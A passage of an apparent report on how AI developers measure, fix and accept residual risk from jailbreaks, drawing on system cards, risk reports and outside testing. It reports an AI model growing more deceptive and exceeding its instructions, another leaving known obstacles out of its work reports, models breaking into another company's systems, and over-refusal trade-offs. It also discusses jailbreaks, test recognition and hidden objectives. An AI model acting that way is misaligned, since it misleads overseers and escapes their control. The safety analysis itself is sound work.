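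| JBShield | 0% in some settings | 46.2% on average, 53.4% at most | Derya and Sunar |
| Derya and Sunar's replacement | Near-perfect detection of the attack that broke JBShield | 7% at most, at 13 times the computing cost | Derya and Sunar |

The last row is the most encouraging, since the defence holds attackers to a 7% success rate and multiplies the resources they need. But JBShield's developers also tested an attack modified to get around their detector, and they reported 0% success. A developer can truthfully report testing adaptive attacks and still have tried weaker ones than the next team will. Derya and Sunar also designed both the defence and the attack, so another team should try to break the defence before anyone relies on the 7% figure.

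These studies have limits as evidence about commercial products. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence held at all, not how hard it would be to break. They warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable between defences. They mostly tested defences one at a time, though they also got past combinations of filters. A company like OpenAI uses several layers and can ban accounts. They also accept that filters remain useful against unsophisticated attackers. The studies do show that a success rate near zero for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, whoever reports it.

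Some fixes still partly work after attackers adapt to them. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents that use add-on skills. An attacker loop first built attacks against the unguarded agent, then adapted to the finished guard with the same settings, sample budget and three rounds of refinement. Attack success fell in all six categories of risk, from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for tampering with the agent's specification. Three rounds is a modest budget compared with the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the comparison is fair, and the breakdown by category shows where the guard is weak.

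Repairs to ordinary software can fail in the same way. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents to attack and repair the same programs in turn. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round that the researchers reviewed, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. The attacker then read the patch, and a later test showed that it could get in again. The rounds are not independent trials, because the same sessions continued across rounds. Still, the failure of the original exploit was an accurate result but a poor guide to whether the program was safe, as the 4% was for the invented chatbot.

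### What a fix costs in useful answers

A developer can lower almost any attack success rate by making the product refuse more. This can cause over-refusal, where the product turns down requests that the developer's own rules allow, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a bank clerk's request for a letter. Over-refusal makes the product less useful, and it also puts the fix at risk, since a company may loosen the safeguard again if enough customers complain.

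Comparisons of defences increasingly weigh attack success and usefulness together. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gave attackers the same number of queries with and without each defence, then chose defences by balancing lower attack success against lost usefulness and memory use. It cites two earlier comparisons, one of 19 attacks against 9 defences, and neither found a defence that was best overall.

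OpenAI publishes both sides for biology. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher being better, and cover the model's own answers without the product's filters. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 scores appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and OpenAI repeated them beside GPT-6 Astra's scores in that model's card.

| Biology test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
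| Safe answers to requests with both good and bad uses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless requests not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, OpenAI accepted slightly less safe answers and cut needless refusals from 8.3% to 1.1%. With Astra it made the answers much safer, and needless refusals rose to 2.2%. Because the table shows both measures, readers can see each trade even if they disagree with it. If it had shown only the top row, on safety, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked like a plain step backwards.

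The figures for the product's filters are less complete. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users, and lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It also reports that its monitors caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material in a deliberately difficult test set, and 94.8% in biology. These figures don't show how often the monitors stop legitimate work, so readers can't tell how much of the extra blocking affected attackers and how much affected security staff.

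### Following one developer from April to July 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July. Both are long and detailed, but a reader who compares them to see what improved runs into four difficulties. OpenAI has a sensible reason for most of the choices that cause them.

OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on the model alone, as it later did with Astra, to check that the model's underlying behaviour meets its standard. This is good engineering, since a strong filter could hide a badly trained model, but the scores would not improve if OpenAI fixed a flaw with a better filter.

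The scores for older models come from recent versions, not the ones OpenAI tested at launch. OpenAI explains that it keeps changing its models, and customers presumably want to compare a new model with the one they use today. But this practice changes the baseline. An update OpenAI published in August 2026 shows by how much, because it lists several versions of GPT-5.5 Instant on the same test. For gory content, the original version scored 0.604, the May update 0.797 and the June update 0.827. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.765, which is worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant that OpenAI compared it with, but better than the original.

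Listing the updates separately also let readers see how much a model improved between releases, which they rarely can. Without the list, the baseline would have included the gain from 0.604 to 0.827, and readers would not have seen it. The August document also shows why version labels matter. ChatGPT users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI told them apart by month. It ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way.

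OpenAI also replaces tests. When nearly every model gets close to full marks, a test is saturated and can no longer show progress. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI had already swapped its old jailbreak benchmark for a harder one, with attackers who adapt over a conversation. In July it merged two categories of hateful content into one. In September it dropped two tests of resistance to hidden instructions, again because recent models had saturated them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both scored 1.000 on one, so its removal makes sense. On the other, OpenAI's July card has no score for GPT-5.5 and reports 0.910 for Sol, so that test could still reveal some failures. OpenAI also ran Sol on the replacement test, where resistance rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Running an older model on the new test lets readers follow progress across the change, at least for one generation.

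A replacement test can favour the new model. For Astra, OpenAI built a fixed set of jailbreaks from programs it had instructed to attack its earlier models. OpenAI notes that those models are therefore expected to score lower. The invented company had the same problem when it counted only attacks that testers had already reported as successful. OpenAI's separate test with adaptive attackers is a better guide because those attackers differed from the ones it used in training.

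Before a release, OpenAI forecasts how often the new model will break OpenAI's rules. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and uses an automatic grader to count the new replies that break the rules. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* and the research paper behind it, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, both explain that the company can check the forecast by repeating the measurement on real traffic after release. This is an unusually good idea for a safety report because the results can show that the forecast was wrong.

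OpenAI did not do this check at the first opportunity, between these two cards. It had called the method experimental in April, and by July it had made so many changes that it considered it "infeasible to fairly validate" the April forecasts. It promised to prioritise validation for future cards. Instead, it used the new method to simulate GPT-5.5 and compared the result with GPT-5.5's real traffic. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for rule-breaking content. This is decent evidence that the new method works, but it is a weaker test than a forecast made in advance because OpenAI already had the real traffic when it ran the simulation.

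The change of method also makes forecasts for different models hard to compare. In April OpenAI forecast that about 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would break its harassment policy. In July it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this sixfold drop probably comes from the new method or from a different mix of conversations, because harassment did not change significantly when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method. Only two categories did: sexual content got worse and replies about mental health got better.

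The July card contains one real before-and-after result. OpenAI's automated attackers found a universal jailbreak and tried it on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of them, so the jailbreak had barely reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, which fell to 0% after OpenAI added further mitigations. The comparison uses the same attack before and after the added mitigations, with the product's safeguards in place, and includes a baseline for what the jailbroken model could do without blocking.

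OpenAI does not identify the mitigations or give results for variations on the attack, and the UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks in the same safeguards. OpenAI limits the 0% to "this attack". It also says in the April card that the final version of GPT-5.5 blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from its outside testing campaigns, and that claim should likewise be limited to those jailbreaks. It would correspond to the row in the invented example that went from 40 to 2.

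### Why one figure cannot cover every kind of harm

A developer may fix one kind of misuse thoroughly and barely touch another, and a single score for the whole model hides this. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) measured safeguards by how long his team at the UK AI Security Institute needed to break them. On one model, the team took about 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests.

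Davies attributes the gap to where companies spend their effort. They have added classifiers and training for a narrow set of dangerous requests, mainly in biology. This also explains why people can post screenshots of a model misbehaving within hours of the company publishing a system card full of strong results. Both can be accurate if the card covers the heavily defended requests and the screenshots come from the rest. Companies that say a model became "more robust" therefore need to specify which harm they mean.

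The time it takes to break a safeguard is a useful measure of a fix because it reflects how much harder the attack has become. Davies's team compared two models released six months apart, breaking the older one in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public and the newer one in more than seven hours. Davies calls the metric "pretty rough", and it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. His team has broken every model it has tested, and he expects attackers to keep getting more sophisticated as defences improve. A safeguard that took seven hours to break one year may take much less the next, even if the developer changes nothing, so a report needs to give the date of the test as well as the model version.

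## How much risk is left, and who decides that it is acceptable

A developer that writes "we have mitigated this" could mean that the reported attacks no longer work, that attacks of that kind no longer work, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Retests can support the first two claims, but they can't show on their own that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer therefore needs an estimate of the residual risk and an acceptance criterion to compare it with. Suppose the company with the bank-letter chatbot expects 10,000 requests for fraudulent letters a month and estimates that at most 0.3% will succeed, which is up to 30 letters. It can release the chatbot if the limit it set before the test was 50 letters a month, but not if the limit was 10. The same 0.3% would be unacceptable for requests where one success might help somebody make a biological weapon.

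### What a clean test rules out

An estimate like 0.3% can come from a test in which every attack failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual approach is to find the value of $p$ at which a clean result would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

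The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

If 1,000 attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 successes per million attempts. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that. One success in the 1,000 attempts would raise the bound to about 0.47%. To rule out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level, a developer would need about three million attempts with no successes.

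Red-team attempts are rarely independent, which makes the real bound worse. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse its siblings. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of size $m$ and the results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts carry roughly as much information as

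$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 prompts are worth about 294, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and that a careful analysis would model the families directly.

Attacks by skilled humans fit the assumption of independent trials even less well. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last refusal, has run one trial. For a second trial, the developer needs a different person who knows nothing about the first attempt. Counting each message as a trial would make the test look a hundred times larger than it was.

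Developers sometimes leave out the figures needed to estimate the remaining risk. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates that the rate per prompt was probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users. For one of the four prompts, the model went wrong in about half of its responses.

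The bound also covers only attempts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that they had little in common. But those queries came mostly from ordinary use, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. Attackers also don't pick prompts at random. If somebody posts a working jailbreak on a forum, everyone who copies it may succeed nearly every time, even if the average success rate over a test set is 0.3%.

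### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Besides bounding the harm rate, Kaur asks how much a clean result should change anyone's belief that a model is safe. The answer depends on the alternatives. Kaur compares an unsafe model, with a harm rate of $p_u$, with an acceptable one, with a lower rate of $p_s$, usually set at half of $p_u$. After $n$ independent prompts without a harmful answer, the odds that the model is the unsafe one change by a factor of

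$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

The evidential ceiling is the most that one result can shift these odds within a fixed testing budget. For a clean test with room for $N_{\max}$ prompts, Kaur measures it in bits, where one bit halves the odds:

$$\text{ceiling} = N_{\max}\left|\log_2 \frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right|.$$

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model would fail on 1% of them and an acceptable one on 0.5%, a run with no failures cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about 14-fold. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should lower that to about 7%. If the failure rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by only about 23%, and the 50% should fall only to about 44%.

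So a clean benchmark is good evidence about common failures, and Kaur argues that critics who dismiss benchmarks entirely are mistaken. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. Only below a rate of about 0.13% does the single failure become more informative. The numbers of clean prompts that Kaur calculates grow quickly as the harm gets rarer:

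| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Prompts to halve the odds that the model is unsafe | Prompts to cut them 10-fold | Prompts to cut them 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test limited to 100,000 prompts that finds no harm cannot halve the odds. For harms this rare, Kaur advises people to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and to say what other evidence the safety claim relies on.

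A regulator can use the same reasoning to work out how large a test must be to meet an acceptance criterion. Suppose it considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is safe. It should then demand a 100-fold cut, which takes 915 clean prompts for a 1-in-100 harm and 92,097 for a 1-in-10,000 harm. A developer could publish that calculation before running the test.

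Kaur used these formulas to audit eight public test suites, of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough that, if a model's harm rate were 1%, the chance of finding no harm would be below 5%. None is large enough to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. The suites are much worse at detecting improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix had halved a 1% harm rate, a developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each version of the model. A developer using AdvBench would have a 22.6% chance.

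The audit uses only the number of prompts from each suite, and Kaur assumed the harm rates. One of the eight suites, XSTest, measures needless refusals, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes can establish and doesn't rank the suites by quality.

The limit of 100,000 prompts is also a choice, and DeepMind's automated attack on its Gopher chatbot used five times as many. But more prompts don't help much if the attacker repeats itself, as DeepMind's did after reward training.

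Better attackers help more than longer lists of test prompts. If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failed campaign gives as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Kaur chose these rates as an illustration. If the red team would also break the acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure means little. To find out which case applies, a developer has to try the red team on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur writes that almost no developers report the result. A team that eventually breaks everything, as Davies's has so far, learns little from another success alone, so it has good reason to report how long the break took.

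All these calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. If it can recognise a test and behave better during it, the harm rate in the test may be a poor estimate of the rate in use.

### When the test cannot see the problem

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, build a broader argument on that possibility. Its steps are:

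1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly ask for evidence that advanced AI models lack dangerous hidden properties, such as secret objectives or a tendency to escape human control.
2. Red-teaming and similar tests observe only what a model outputs.
3. A model that hides a bad property during testing leaves the same record as a model that doesn't have it.
4. Evidence from inside the model could help to tell the two apart, but independent checkers rarely get the access they would need to collect it.
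5. The rules therefore presume a kind of checking that outsiders cannot currently carry out.

Seth and Sankarapu call this mismatch the audit gap. They call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may well be true. By this definition, a system card's claim that the company fixed a jailbreak is fragile if outsiders cannot repeat the retest.

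The step about hidden properties is the strongest part of the argument, and it now applies to real models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

The part of the argument about what the rules demand is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks by the level of access that the evidence each one calls for seems to presume, but they checked only four against the primary text. They also acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law by vouching for itself. A lawyer could reply that most such rules ask for reasonable testing, not proof that a hidden objective is absent.

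To support the step about access, they cite an experiment in which teams tried to uncover a hidden objective in a model. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did clearly better than a team without access to the data. In another experiment, detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Both results depended on access that outside checkers don't normally have.

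One objection Seth and Sankarapu answer is that AI can rely on tests and structured safety arguments, as aviation and medicine do. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced models fail. They agree that ordinary testing is often adequate for narrow, checkable claims, such as whether a chatbot still writes bank letters. Their argument therefore does not apply to most jailbreak fixes and mainly concerns harms that a model might conceal.

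They think the strongest objection is that evidence from a model's internals could be just as fragile. A detector may work in one laboratory and for the wrong reason. They propose requiring three kinds of internal evidence to agree, having someone other than the developer set minimum scores in advance, and publishing the result even when the check fails. If that doesn't work, they propose that governments ask companies to prove narrower claims.

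Another objection comes from researchers who work on AI control, which means designing safeguards that hold even if the model is hostile. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control concerns the safeguards, while internal evidence concerns the model. That is true, but the objection has more force than they allow when a company is deciding whether to release a product. The company wants to know how much harm the product will do, and strong monitoring can keep that harm low even if nobody knows what hidden goals the model may have, as long as the model runs only where it is monitored.

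Seth and Sankarapu would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models.

### Anthropic's attempt to state the remaining risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the conclusion into smaller claims so that critics can challenge specific steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted 186-page document published on 14 August, largely follows this form in discussing misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend.

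The misalignment argument has eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment which affects most of a model's behaviour, and which Anthropic hasn't noticed, is "very unlikely". Four claims support this one. Two call such misalignment "unlikely", one based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and the other on its alignment tests. The other two call it "somewhat unlikely", one based on Anthropic's experience with adversarially designed training and the other on how it trained these models.

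Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. If a model could recognise tests, that might undermine both the alignment tests and some of the reassuring experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A reader who accepted every claim Anthropic made would still not arrive at its published risk rating. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, which seems a sensible precaution.

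The section on biological weapons gives a more detailed argument about misuse, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the section's figures. Anthropic has classifiers that should stop its models from helping anyone make such a weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

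Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It got there as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the company's models, screened everything the users had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
2. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those.
3. Deliberate red-teaming exercises accounted for all but 62 of the rest, which leaves 378 red-teaming transcripts.
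4. Staff read the 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either good or bad ends.

Anthropic added that most of the conversations were short.

This is much better evidence than a bare assurance because someone could challenge the number at each step. The screening step is the hardest to judge from outside. Staff read the conversations the model had flagged, so their review shows little about the dangerous ones it missed. Anthropic could measure how often the model misses them by planting known dangerous transcripts among the rest and counting how many it flags.

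Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts is also riskier than it looks. Anthropic accepts in a footnote that a would-be attacker could probably have got hired by one of its contractors. A red-teaming job would have been enough, and it would have given the attacker a good excuse for asking about weapons. The 30 random transcripts are a check on this, but by the 3/n rule, a clean sample of 30 is still consistent with up to about a tenth of such transcripts being real misuse.

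After the discovery, Anthropic wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractor platforms. Even a perfect measurement of how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks would have missed the problem, because nobody on those platforms had to get past the classifiers.

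### What readers of the Risk Report take on trust

Readers can't see the transcripts or parts of the argument. In another report under the same policy, Anthropic says it removes text that could increase misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. Internal staff and some outside reviewers see the removed text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic also had a copy of its model Mythos 5 review a draft of its August report, with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 wrote that the misalignment section was candid and largely faithful, but that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed the whole account of one of the incidents most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A review by one of the models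 under assessment is a weak guarantee, as Mythos 5 acknowledged in the review, but this one alerts readers to an omission.

Human reviewers have found that a risk rating can be right even when the published argument for it is weak. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research. Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk "very low", partly because of a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the rating because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

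For the August report, METR had access to extensive non-public data on the same subject. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The reviewers of the misalignment section had much less information. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

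Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's criterion for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to cause harm. By August it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, since the old wording was vague. But a reader told only that the models are below the threshold would not know that they might have been above the old one.

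### Holding a model back

A company accepts the remaining risk when it releases a model, whatever it calls that decision in its documents. Unlike the developers in the 2022 and 2023 case studies, Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed or withheld models in 2026, and each gave some explanation.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of concerns about hacking. It published the model's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April and offered the model only to selected partners, who used it to strengthen their own defences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the delay in general release in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, "when we had stronger cyber safeguards in place". He believes the company lost much of a lead of several months by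 waiting.

That explanation covers which kind of safeguard had to improve, but not how good it had to be. A reader could reasonably conclude that the June safeguards were better than the April ones. To judge whether the June ones were good enough, the reader would need a measure, such as how long a skilled team takes to break them, and the value Anthropic was aiming for.

Limiting access also left some risk. The Next Web reports that a few workers at Anthropic's contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The company says nobody took the model's weights or accessed customer data.

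OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its release, which it had planned for October. The headline of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's summary of the problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

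The cancellation is better evidence that OpenAI has a real criterion than a statement of principle would be, because the company gave up a planned product, but it doesn't show what threshold a model must meet. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI wanted the cancelled model to be better at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

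The missing threshold matters for judging GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting to users was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and met the same threshold, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness because other results were good. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing GPT-6.1's and GPT-6.2's scores on the same tests, along with the score it required.

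The GPT-6.2 card also describes a fix. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. In thezvi's reading of the results, this partly solved the problem. So OpenAI released a model with a regression that it had found, reduced and disclosed, which gives readers more information for judging the remaining risk than the word "mitigated" would.

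A developer may have to decide whether to accept residual risk long before release, because a model that can attack other systems can do harm while the company is still training it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI cited the postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra there as a way to gain time to meet its safety criteria, and also mentioned pauses in internal training. OpenAI had earlier explained one of these pauses. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it stopped some training for two weeks to isolate the machines and extend its monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer while it set higher requirements for the training environment.

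Anthropic took a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. In it, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Readers learn which safeguard is holding up the release but not when the condition is met, since any improvement would satisfy that wording. To judge that, they would need to know how often the filters fail now and how often Anthropic would allow them to fail.

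Withholding a model does not bring the risk to zero either. Anthropic has no plans to release the model it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the August report still assesses the danger from its use inside the company. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely through internal use than through outside use. Keeping a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but the model could still misbehave when staff give it wide access.

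### Whose decision it is

In each of these cases the company wrote the criterion, ran most of the tests and decided whether the model had passed. It could also change the criterion. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the policy that replaced it, the chief executive, the board and a separate trust are among those who can veto major advances in capability. But thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the policy depends on the company making a "strong argument" for safety and that Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so outsiders have to trust the people involved.

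Letting companies change their risk thresholds has some advantages. A threshold fixed in 2023 could easily have measured the wrong danger by 2026, and a company that expects to be held to a threshold forever has a reason to set it low. Companies could reduce both problems by publishing the criterion for each model before testing it and explaining any change from the previous criterion.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. Amodei has himself argued for giving governments the power to block releases. This would help with the conflict of interest, because officials don't lose revenue when a launch is delayed, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence. An official who received only the developer's summary would have to trust the same screening models, redactions and unexplained thresholds as everyone else,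 unless the government could also send in people to attack the safeguards.

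## When outsiders tested the safeguards: cases from 2025 and 2026

Government testers from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, attack the safeguards of commercial models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Other testers, such as nonprofit researchers, attack products without an invitation.

A fix is better confirmed when the people who found the flaw attack the repaired system themselves, because they know exactly what they did the first time and can easily try something similar. A developer's own retest is weaker evidence, because the developer chooses the attacks and has a product to sell. The table sorts six cases by how far anyone confirmed the fix.

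| Case and tester | Access | Finding | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology (2025): UK institute | Prototypes, internal guidance, monitors' reasoning | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | Product repairs, enforcement changes, classifier training | By the finder, repeatedly |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity (2026): UK institute | Monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Mitigations for the reported jailbreaks | By the finder between rounds; no result for the last fixes |
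| Claude Fable 5 (2026): Amazon researchers | Not stated | A way around the cybersecurity safeguards | New classifier | By Anthropic and CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 (2026): four private firms | Copy of the product, monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels | Number not stated | OpenAI reports mitigating all findings | By OpenAI; no results published |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity (2026): UK institute | Not described in detail | One universal jailbreak, after six hours | Several updates | Not possible on the final version |
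| ChatGPT Agent, security (2025): CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Two vulnerabilities | Repaired within one business day | Not stated |

### Fixes that the finder attacked again

From May 2025 the UK institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. This cycle continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent (a version of the chatbot that can browse websites and use a computer for its user) in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

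In response to the reports, OpenAI repaired parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers on particular weaknesses. It also measured its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks the institute had found. Some of the flaws were configuration mistakes that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Like the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, these mistakes would have undermined even a very good classifier.

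According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. This is the best evidence for a fix in any of the six cases, because the judgement comes from the people who kept attacking. The evidence would be stronger with figures, such as how many hours an attack took in May and in August.

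The institute could still find universal attacks at the end, so the remaining protection depended on what happens to an attacker who sets off all those flags. OpenAI expects usage monitoring to catch such a person and eventually lead to a ban. That is plausible, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so the exercise did not show whether a ban would come in time or how someone with several accounts would fare.

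A year later, the institute tested GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in the same way and found universal jailbreaks in every round up to the launch. OpenAI acknowledges that the institute often developed them within hours and that they appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive hacking.

OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak that works for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would face rapidly rising costs and get worse results. But some of the institute's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which makes them the kind of jailbreak OpenAI most wants to stop.

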